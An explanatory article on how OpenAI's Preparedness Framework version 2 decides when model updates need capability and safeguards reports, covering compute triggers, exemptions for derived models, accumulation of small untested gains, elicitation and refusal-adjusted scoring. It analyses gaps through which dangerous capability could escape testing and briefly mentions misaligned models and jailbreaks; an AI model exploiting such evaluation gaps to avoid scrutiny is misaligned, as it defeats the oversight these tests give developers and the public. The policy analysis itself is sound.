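# How OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework handles frequent model updates

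## OpenAI's safety framework before April 2025, and why faster releases strained it

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy for testing its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and deciding what protections a model needs before release. OpenAI published a beta version in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025.

In the sixteen months between the beta framework and version 2, OpenAI found a way to make its models much better without a large new training run, and it began to release improved models more often. The beta's only numerical rule about when to test depended on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI wrote version 2 partly to address this mismatch.

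### What the framework guards against

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, and the company has other policies for lesser harms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is version 2, harm counts as severe if it kills or seriously injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the term "catastrophic risk" with much the same meaning, and explicitly included threats to human existence.

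A Tracked Category is an area of capability that OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers. The three in Version 2 are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal route from the model to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI tracked persuasion under the beta but dropped it because it did not meet these criteria.

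Within each category, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. Each describes something a model could do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk. High means the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical means it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
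| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
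| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, a late or missed test had done little harm until then. But OpenAI also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could pose such risks.

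### When the beta called for tests

The beta was one of several similar company policies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, its structure resembles an outline that ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, published in September 2023 after helping the rival developer Anthropic write its own policy. All such policies need a rule for when to test for danger, because a developer cannot run every test on every version of a model.

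OpenAI's broad rule required staff to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This specifically included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model. The beta doesn't define *effective* compute, but researchers generally use the term for training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Suppose engineers find an algorithm that produces an equally good model with half the calculation. If they train with it using as much calculation as before, effective compute doubles. Increases in calculation and efficiency multiply, so using 1.5 times as much calculation with a method 1.4 times as efficient raises effective compute by a factor of 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, enough to trigger the rule.

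The doubling rule was the part of the framework that OpenAI advertised. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a summary in which the company promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". That wording suits a single long training run with periodic evaluations. The same commentary warned that a developer who treats safety requirements as a checklist can meet them all and still lose the benefit they were meant to provide.

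OpenAI wanted each round of tests to show the worst case it knew how to produce. A finished chatbot may fail a test on making pathogens only because its training has taught it to refuse. So evaluators were supposed to test both base models, with prompts tailored to the task, and versions fine-tuned (given extra training on a narrow set of examples) for the particular misuse, with no protections in place. This testing is expensive because it requires special datasets, further training and often outside experts. People later disputed whether OpenAI kept doing it.

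OpenAI recorded the results on a scorecard. The beta framework had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical. In the CBRN category, for example, low meant that a model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and medium meant that it meaningfully helped experts create a known threat. A model reached high if it helped someone who had taken an introductory biology course do the same, and critical if anyone could get that help.

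Every category had two scores, one before mitigation and one after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. To get the second score, evaluators reran the same tests on the model with mitigations in place. OpenAI described this method as flawed when dropping it in 2025.

The Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was to send a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, the board of directors and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that advises on these decisions. The report included the current scorecard, forecasts, signs of unfamiliar risks and any protective steps the team proposed. The recipients could change how often it was sent, and the team could ask for faster handling in an emergency.

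In one of the beta framework's worked examples, the team discovers a much better prompting technique, and its revised projections show a model still in training reaching the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months. So OpenAI knew in 2023 that capability could jump suddenly for reasons other than scale, though in the example it still has six months to act.

The first big use of the scheme ran short of time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. The Preparedness team had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and rehearsed before the model arrived. It had also warned the SAG that there would be little time to study the results. If the tests found anything alarming, the plan was to launch an earlier version that the team had already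 tested.

A member of the team told the paper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it". A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so the pressure that came later was partly due to launch dates and not only to new training methods.

### Why reasoning models upset the scheme

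Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. The largest runs take months. Post-training is all the training that follows, and for a long time it was a small final step.

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, relied heavily on reinforcement learning in its post-training. In this method, a model attempts hard problems, writes out its reasoning and gets feedback on the result. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. o1 did far better on difficult science and mathematics questions without much more training compute.

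Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had until then received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. With the new methods, a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough, and it varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning behind R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost only about $1 million.

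Under a rule that requires new tests only when raw compute doubles, a developer could scale up post-training, the most productive part of training, a hundredfold without triggering any. For a model with 100 units of pre-training compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, multiplying post-training by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9 percent. Multiplying it by a hundred raises the total to 200, still just short of double.

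Effective compute should do better because it includes gains in method, but it is hard to measure. In the same month as the beta came out, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common scale for improvements made after pre-training. They measure how well a model trained with compute *C* performs with the improvement, then estimate the compute *C′* that a model without it would have needed to perform equally well. The ratio *C′/C* is the compute-equivalent gain.

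Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. By that measure, many cheap changes would have set off a twofold trigger. They used other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate, but they thought the overall picture was informative.

The figures also depend heavily on the task. Training a model to follow human instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language benchmarks, so no single number measures how far effective compute has risen after a round of post-training. To measure the rise for biology, for example, a developer has to test the model on biology, and the trigger was meant to determine when to run that test.

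On paper, the beta still covered such cases. Reasoning training surely counted as a major algorithmic breakthrough when o1 arrived, and the clause about "any non-trivial capability change" had no exceptions. The harder problem was probably the number of refinements that follow a breakthrough, each cheap to produce and possibly significant. Read strictly, the beta required a new round of worst-case testing for each one, including tests of fine-tuned versions.

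OpenAI's own results soon showed that scale had become a poor guide to a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. In the system card (the public safety document) for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the model as its largest yet, with more than ten times the computational efficiency of GPT-4. The SAG rated it medium risk overall, but it scored below the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on most of the Preparedness tests. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released that August, was also better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, despite probably having received less training compute.

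The low compute needs of post-training also explain much of the faster pace. A developer that already has a good base model can train it further and release the result without waiting months for a new one. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to do so, and Epoch attributes the choices behind GPT-5 partly to market pressure. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the easy gains would last. He argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could multiply this kind of training so quickly only because they started from a very low base. His argument is a reason to expect the pace to slow eventually, but safety teams in early 2025 still faced frequent releases.

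OpenAI gave a similar explanation in version 2, which lists more frequent deployment as one of four reasons for the revision. It wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it could release better models more often than ever. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), added that some of these improvements came without major new training runs. The company responded with a growing suite of automated tests that could keep up with faster releases, and with slower investigations by experts to check that those tests measured the right things.

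OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in version 2. Coverage now depends on whether a release could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI also dropped the monthly report and replaced the scorecard with a Capabilities Report on each covered model. It removed the low and medium levels, which it said had not affected how it did the work in practice.

### The report of shortened testing

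Four days before version 2 appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had eight sources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, while testers of the forthcoming o3 had days. People involved described the work as less thorough and short of resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester from the Financial Times report as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

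The sources were anonymous, but OpenAI's own documents make the claim that testers had only days credible, at least for external testers. According to the GPT-4.5 system card, METR had access to the model for seven days. The complaint has since spread beyond OpenAI. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers of frontier models were getting days instead of the weeks they once had.

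The Financial Times also reported that some tests had used checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model saved during training, instead of the model released to the public. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The GPT-4.5 system card partly supports both sides. METR had its seven days with an earlier checkpoint, but OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and a final automated sweep on the model it launched. Still, "nearly identical" is a weaker assurance than it would have been two years earlier. If brief post-training can add real capability, as OpenAI was about to argue in version 2, a model can change in important ways between the last checkpoint an outsider sees and the release.

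Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the shorter schedule. He argued that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also records. His argument has some merit, since six months is not a standard in itself and a computer can rerun thousands of questions overnight. But automation does little to shorten a laboratory study or an expert's attempt to draw out what a model can do, and the report's sources complained about thoroughness as well as speed. Heidecke's defence holds only to the extent that the automated tests are good substitutes for the slower ones.

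## Which model updates require new capability and safeguards reports

In section 3.2 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a narrower rule for which model updates need safety tests than in the beta, which called for testing after any non-trivial change. OpenAI plans to revise the framework again, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

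### The coverage test

The framework covers a new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks associated with that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document in which OpenAI describes its protections against a severe risk and the evidence that they work.

Each of the three Tracked Categories has a High and a Critical threshold, and the framework covers an update if any one of these six thresholds meets both conditions. Suppose OpenAI updates a model that already has a Safeguards Report for High capability in biology. The framework covers the update if the model might also reach High in cybersecurity for the first time, even if the update raises no new question about biology.

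The rule applies to deployments, which in effect means a model plus its features, the software around it and the people who can use it. OpenAI may therefore need to run new tests when it offers an unchanged model in a new way, but may not need to after retraining a model.

OpenAI does not say what probability counts as a "plausible chance". It is presumably lower than 50 percent, because OpenAI uses a stronger phrase elsewhere in the framework, where it says it will start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold. But two careful people could still disagree about whether a 2 percent chance of an update reaching High is plausible.

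The new rule can apply to a round of post-training that uses little compute as easily as to a huge training run, which avoids the main weakness of the beta's doubling rule. But it is harder to check, because engineers know roughly how much compute they have used before they test anything, whereas someone has to judge whether a chance is plausible. OpenAI doesn't say who makes that judgement, except that the SAG decides ambiguous cases.

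OpenAI did not mention the end of the doubling rule or the new coverage test in any of the twelve entries in the change log at the back of version 2. The blogger thezvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" for the framework to cover. Section 3.2 requires evaluations during training only if OpenAI has already forecast such a risk, whereas the beta framework required them routinely.

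### The four kinds of release OpenAI lists

OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments, but a release that fits none of them may still meet the general test.

The framework's tests apply, among other cases, to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3. These models go through the tests even if OpenAI expects them to fall well short of High. But OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model". According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about meeting Californian and European rules, the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in those laws. An improved version of o3 might therefore count as a new frontier model or as an update to an old one. OpenAI probably meant only new generations, because it would have had no reason to list incremental updates separately if every improved version counted.

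Another example is any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself. Better software around an old model could therefore bring the model under the framework without new training. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this wide scope.

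Internal use matters most in cybersecurity, where OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) before it deploys a High-capability model internally at large scale.

The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the model's Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies as a result. Examples include enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and retrain the model on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot monitor its use or cut off access.

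thezvi drew a useful consequence from this. A safety assessment can't clear a model in general, only under particular conditions, so evaluators should state their assumptions. Instead of simply rating a model medium risk, they should rate it medium on condition that customers cannot fine-tune it, that named safeguards are in place, and that the surrounding software has only certain abilities. If an assumption fails, someone has to test again. Such a list would make OpenAI's rule much easier to apply, because staff could check a proposed change against it line by line. OpenAI doesn't require one, although a Capabilities Report could include it.

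The list includes incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This example is the most relevant to frequent releases. Its wording is odd because the increase must be unexpected as well as significant, which would leave out a large improvement that OpenAI had planned.

The general test would still cover a planned improvement that might reach a threshold. OpenAI may also have assumed it would treat any big planned improvement as a new frontier model. But staff who worked only from the list could wrongly conclude that an expected capability increase doesn't matter.

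### The exception in footnote 6

A footnote to the example about incremental updates covers models derived from other models. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that it has already found to be below High, the result will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run and often slightly worse.

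This is a sensible starting point for distilled and quantized models. If a model was not dangerous, a smaller or less precise copy rarely will be, and fully testing every copy would take time away from riskier releases. The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training and can add capability with little compute. The term also covers everything from a small adjustment of tone to extensive training on difficult tasks.

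OpenAI's exception for derived models mentions "additional safety measures" but not tests. The phrase probably includes the tests and the Capabilities Report. If it covered only safeguards, the exception would have no effect, because the framework doesn't require safeguards for models below High anyway.

The exception doesn't apply when the original model reached High. OpenAI gives no special rule for that situation, so staff have to use the general test. OpenAI also doesn't say what to do if the original was High in biology but below High in cybersecurity. The cautious approach would be to apply the exception only in the categories where the original was below High.

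In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how easily people could work around them. They concluded that OpenAI requests the evaluation of some risks but does not demand it for any, because the chief executive controls the resources for testing and can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group.

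Hardly any voluntary company policy would meet that standard. The criticism is stronger for updates than for major models, though, because a company that wanted to skip a test wouldn't need to override anyone. It could decide that the capability increase was expected, or not significant.

### What goes into each report, and in what order

A covered model first goes through OpenAI's automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and send it to the SAG, which decides whether the model has reached a threshold. If not, the process can stop there, without a Safeguards Report.

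If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. The report should identify the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm and match each with safeguards and security controls. It should also describe how well the safeguards work, assess the remaining risk, and state any notable limitations in the information.

Staff are supposed to identify each plausible route to severe harm, choose safeguards against it, and then decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. For example, a beginner might trick a model with High biological capability into helping to make a known pathogen. To prevent this, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, monitor conversations for dangerous requests, and check users' identities.

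The evidence might include how much effort expert attackers need to get past the model's refusals, how quickly staff fix a newly discovered trick, and how easily a banned user can open new accounts. The framework's appendix gives measures like these as examples, not as a checklist. OpenAI plans separately for a misaligned model that causes harm without a malicious user.

The Capabilities Report comes first in principle, but if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards without waiting for the report or the formal decision. Starting early matters more when releases are frequent, because a company may be able to train an update faster than it can build a new monitoring system. OpenAI had already noted in the beta version of the framework that many protections against high risks take time to prepare.

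OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments would need few new ones and little new stress-testing. This reuse is a major reason frequent releases are practical under version 2. For example, if OpenAI already monitors conversations about biology, it can use the same system for an updated model.

Safeguards such as monitoring and identity checks are part of the service and can work in much the same way whichever model is behind them. But further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so an updated model needs new evidence that it still refuses them.

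OpenAI doesn't make this distinction. The evidence it suggests includes how common jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's refusals, were in earlier deployments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* questioned how much such records could show about a sophisticated team repeatedly attacking a new model. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but if an update reused old safeguards without new stress-testing, that evidence might arrive only after release.

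### What OpenAI promises to publish

Both reports are internal. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and the reports that go to the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

In version 2, OpenAI promises a separate public account, usually in a system card, only for "major deployments". This account is meant to describe the scope of the testing, the results for each Tracked Category, OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model and anything else that was decisive. If the model is above the High capability threshold, OpenAI will add information about the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarize any of this, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

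The capability and safeguards reports are internal documents, separate from OpenAI's public account. When OpenAI announced version 2, it promised to keep publishing its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier model release, which it can do without publishing the reports behind them. This promise may have encouraged The Decoder's reading, which was that OpenAI planned to release both kinds of report publicly with each new model. An incremental update may also be neither a frontier model release nor a major deployment, and OpenAI defines neither term.

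So OpenAI could test an update, write a Capabilities Report and get a decision from the SAG without leaving any public record. It could also decide that the framework didn't cover the update and publish nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the disclosure promise but expected OpenAI to keep sharing about as much as it already did. The commentary considered that inadequate, both on the tests and on elicitation, which is evaluators' effort to draw out the most a model can do.

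### Four updates worked through

Suppose OpenAI has tested a model, found it below High in every category, and now wants to offer a quantized copy through the same service. Under footnote 6, OpenAI needs no new report, because the copy should be no more capable than the original and customers will use it in the same way. If OpenAI instead released the copy's weights for people to run on their own computers, it could need a new report, because the original tests may have assumed that OpenAI would keep control of the model.

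The framework is harder to apply to a stronger update of a model already rated High. For example, a model might be rated High in biology and have a Safeguards Report, and the new version might be much better at solving laboratory problems. Footnote 6 doesn't apply, because the original was not below High. Staff must judge whether the new version might plausibly reach Critical in biology, or High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If so, and no other report addresses those risks, the framework covers the new version.

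If not, the update seems to need no new report, because a Safeguards Report for High biological capability already exists. Skipping a new report would be a mistake if the old one's conclusions depended on how capable the old version was. High covers a broad range of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that the definition of High for biology leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Safeguards that leave little risk with a model near the bottom of that range may leave much more with one near the top.

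There is a good argument that the old report doesn't address the new version's risks. OpenAI requires each Safeguards Report to assess the remaining risk of the specific deployment, and the SAG has to consider the model's capability level when it judges the safeguards. The careful course would be to write a new Capabilities Report and revise the Safeguards Report, keeping the existing protections where they still work.

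Greater autonomy could also make the old report out of date. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, but does not formally track it. For a model with this ability that is also High in a Tracked Category, OpenAI lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response". An update that made a High model more autonomous might therefore need new safeguards even if the model's biological capabilities had not improved.

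If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an old model, they can train it on specialist material or weaken its refusals, even though OpenAI hasn't changed the model itself. OpenAI already tries to test versions that almost never refuse, so the loss of refusals alone shouldn't alter the capability results, but specialist training might. OpenAI says its tests should reflect the access it expects users to have, so staff would need to test a version fine-tuned for misuse before relying on the old Capabilities Report. They would also need to revise any Safeguards Report that relied on refusals.

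If the old model is so weak that no realistic fine-tuning could bring it near the High threshold, the existing report may still reasonably apply. Footnote 6 doesn't settle the question, because it concerns models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself.

Finally, suppose OpenAI distils a small model from one that was below High. It expects the small model to be weaker, but routine checks show that it is much better than the original at finding flaws in software. The exception in footnote 6 no longer applies, so the framework covers the model. Staff run the automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the SAG. If the model is still below High, OpenAI can release it without further safeguards. If it has reached High, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report and sufficient protections before release.

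The result depends on the routine checks. If nobody had checked the small model's ability to find software flaws, OpenAI would have had no reason to suspect an increase and could have released the model under the exception without a new report.

### How small updates can add up

An indicative threshold is a score on an automated test, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose the indicative threshold for High on some test is 70 and a fully tested model scores 50. OpenAI then releases five updates, each of which would raise the score by 4 points if anyone ran the test.

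| Version | Score if tested | Increase over previous version | Increase since last full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fully tested | 50 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Update 4 | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Update 5 | 70 | 4 | 20 |

None of the steps looks remarkable, but the fifth update reaches the indicative threshold. If OpenAI releases that update without testing it, it may be releasing a model with High capability without the safeguards required at that level.

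Suppose staff consider any increase of more than 10 points significant. If they compare each update with the previous version, they see an increase of 4 every time and never run the full tests. If they instead compare each update with the last fully tested version, the increase passes 10 at the third update, and they run the full tests while the model is still at 62. More generally, if each update adds *g* points and an increase must exceed *d* to be significant, comparing with the last fully tested version triggers full testing at the first update *n* for which *n* × *g* > *d*. Comparing with the previous version triggers it only if *g* > *d*.

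OpenAI doesn't say whether to compare the second update with the original model or with the first update. A strict reading of footnote 6 supports using the original, which is safer. The exception applies to a model derived from one that OpenAI has "previously determined" to be below High. OpenAI made that determination for the original but not for the first update, which skipped the tests. The second update can therefore qualify only as a derivative of the original, so the natural comparison is with the original's score of 50. But staff in a hurry could treat the decision to exempt the first update as a determination that it was below High, and compare the second update with the first instead.

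The word "unexpectedly" makes the problem worse. If staff had forecast 4 points per update, they would have expected a total increase of 20 after five updates, whichever version they used for comparison. The general coverage test avoids this gap because it depends on the level a model might reach, and an update that staff expect to score 66 or 70 clearly has a plausible chance of reaching High. But staff need to know roughly how capable the model already is to apply the test, and after four exempt updates the last recorded score is still 50.

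The beta's doubling rule gave some protection against this, because it is naturally read as counting from the last test. If each of the five updates had raised effective compute by 15 percent, together they would have multiplied it by 1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01, just enough for the fifth to trigger new tests. The beta's monthly reports also gave staff a regular occasion to look again, however small the latest change. In May 2026, OpenAI gave a starting point for one kind of comparison when it referred to capabilities changing materially "since the last update" of a separate report required under European rules.

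A safety buffer would also help. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that OpenAI nevertheless mentions no buffer to allow for this. With a 10-point buffer in the invented example, OpenAI would act at 60 and the third update would pass that point, although someone would still have to run the test.

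### Knowing that an increase is unexpected

OpenAI requires automated tests for every covered model. But whether an incremental update is covered may depend on whether it has raised capability unexpectedly, and the obvious way to find out is to run the tests. There are several ways around this circularity, each with limits.

Developers measure a model's general performance during development, and a large jump in coding or science would be a reason to look further. But Davidson and colleagues found that post-training can improve some skills much more than others. A model's average performance could stay flat while its ability to help with a pathogen increased.

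Staff also know what they trained the model to do. If an update involved a lot of training on finding software vulnerabilities, that alone could be "reason to believe" that the model's cybersecurity skills had improved. This is less reliable for unintended effects. For example, training on general reasoning might also improve a model's biology skills.

The most reliable solution would be to run the automated tests on every update, including those that seem exempt, and start the full process whenever a score rises sharply or nears an indicative threshold. This would largely solve the accumulation problem, because staff would have a current score for each version. But OpenAI requires the tests only for covered models, so this wider screening would be voluntary under version 2.

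Even then, staff could only call a result unexpected if they had recorded a forecast before the tests. Without one, they could easily decide afterwards that a large increase was no surprise. Section 3.2 does not require a forecast for each update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that version 2 hardly mentions forecasting capabilities, and describes the beta as better in this respect.

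## How automated evaluations screen an update

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on each update the framework covers. Most measure a proxy, meaning an ability that is safe to test and that someone would need to cause severe harm. For example, OpenAI can ask the model to find the mistake in a set of laboratory instructions, since it can't ask a novice to build a biological weapon with the model's help.

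If a score passes the test's indicative threshold, the SAG can ask for a deep dive, a slower investigation that might involve expert attackers, outside evaluators or laboratory work.

### An update from August 2026

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the smaller Luna, for ChatGPT, four weeks after the system card for the original models. OpenAI had already rated the originals High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes in unusual detail how such an update is tested.

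In biology, OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold. Each of the two updated models passed the indicative threshold on three, so OpenAI continued to treat both as High. It also ran two of its three tests for Critical, and the scores fell short. It skipped the third because, under a "currently applicable majority rule", its result could not change the outcome.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints instead of the released models, a practice that had already drawn criticism in 2025. It wrote that it had added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" after those checkpoints, but other training could still have improved those capabilities unintentionally.

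OpenAI did not test the new Sol for AI self-improvement. It reasoned that the model performed much like the July version on several general intelligence tests, and that the July version was below the High threshold.

Version 2 requires every covered model to undergo "the suite of Scalable Evaluations" before deployment. Perhaps OpenAI takes this to mean only the tests that could affect the decision, or perhaps it didn't consider the August update formally covered. Omitting the self-improvement tests is harder to defend, because general scores can miss a gain in one skill. The risk was probably small for a four-week update, but skipping tests for that reason can let small gains accumulate over many updates.

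In section 3.3 of version 2, OpenAI describes a holistic judgement, in which the SAG weighs the scores along with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. It does not mention a majority rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three tests catches 80 percent of the models that have really crossed a threshold and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, and that their errors are independent. Requiring at least two tests to flag a model would catch 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 90 percent of the real crossings and wrongly flag about 3 percent of the other models. Acting on any single flag would catch 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99 percent and wrongly flag about 27 percent.

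A majority rule therefore avoids a lot of needless work but misses more of the dangerous models. At the Critical level, where a miss would be worst, a single alarm seems a better trigger for a deep dive.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. In version 2, OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker it has in mind could extract from the model. Testers should use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps), and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model as an attacker might, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in 2025.

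One of the most important settings is reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. In August, OpenAI tested dangerous capabilities at maximum effort and ordinary safety at the lowest. For the original models a month earlier, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced single scores with curves across effort levels. Curves are more useful to a safety reviewer because they show whether the score is still rising at the highest effort tested.

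The highest setting isn't always obvious. OpenAI sells Pro versions of some models, which have a larger inference budget (the computation spent on each answer). In its safety document for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised for the life sciences, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro as having roughly ten times the inference budget and expected it to outperform the specialised model in some areas.

The commentary *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro without published safety results. It argued that Pro's much higher price and separate listing for developers showed that OpenAI regarded it as a distinct model. It also conceded that outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI has promised about Pro scores.

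A test can also understate a model's ability when the model refuses to answer. On TroubleshootingBench, a biology test, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent after an adjustment for refusals, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On a different biology test, OpenAI makes this adjustment by counting every refusal as a success. If it did the same here, Astra refused about 15 percent of the questions, or about 23 of the 156.

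The refusals didn't affect the result, because both figures were above the indicative threshold of 36.4 percent. They could affect the result when a score is close to the threshold. In August, Sol scored about 10 points below the threshold on another biology test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, and a 15-point adjustment would have put it above.

For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't refuse requests. This version did slightly better than the ordinary one on some tests and slightly worse on others. OpenAI reported the higher result in its summary of at least one test, which is the right choice when measuring the most a model can do.

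Even very thorough testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that scores low might do better with a different prompt, other tools or extra training. OpenAI promises to watch for better techniques and to reassess its evaluations as needed.

OpenAI's wording is not always so careful. In the August document, OpenAI wrote that it used maximum effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities", and later that its evaluations "represent a lower bound". The statements are compatible if the first refers to the settings OpenAI offers and the second to everything an attacker might try, but only the second is relevant to whether a model could cause severe harm.

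### Misses and false alarms

OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real threshold crossings, and recall is the share of real crossings that the tests catch. Moving an indicative threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. When crossings are rare, precision can be poor even with a good test.

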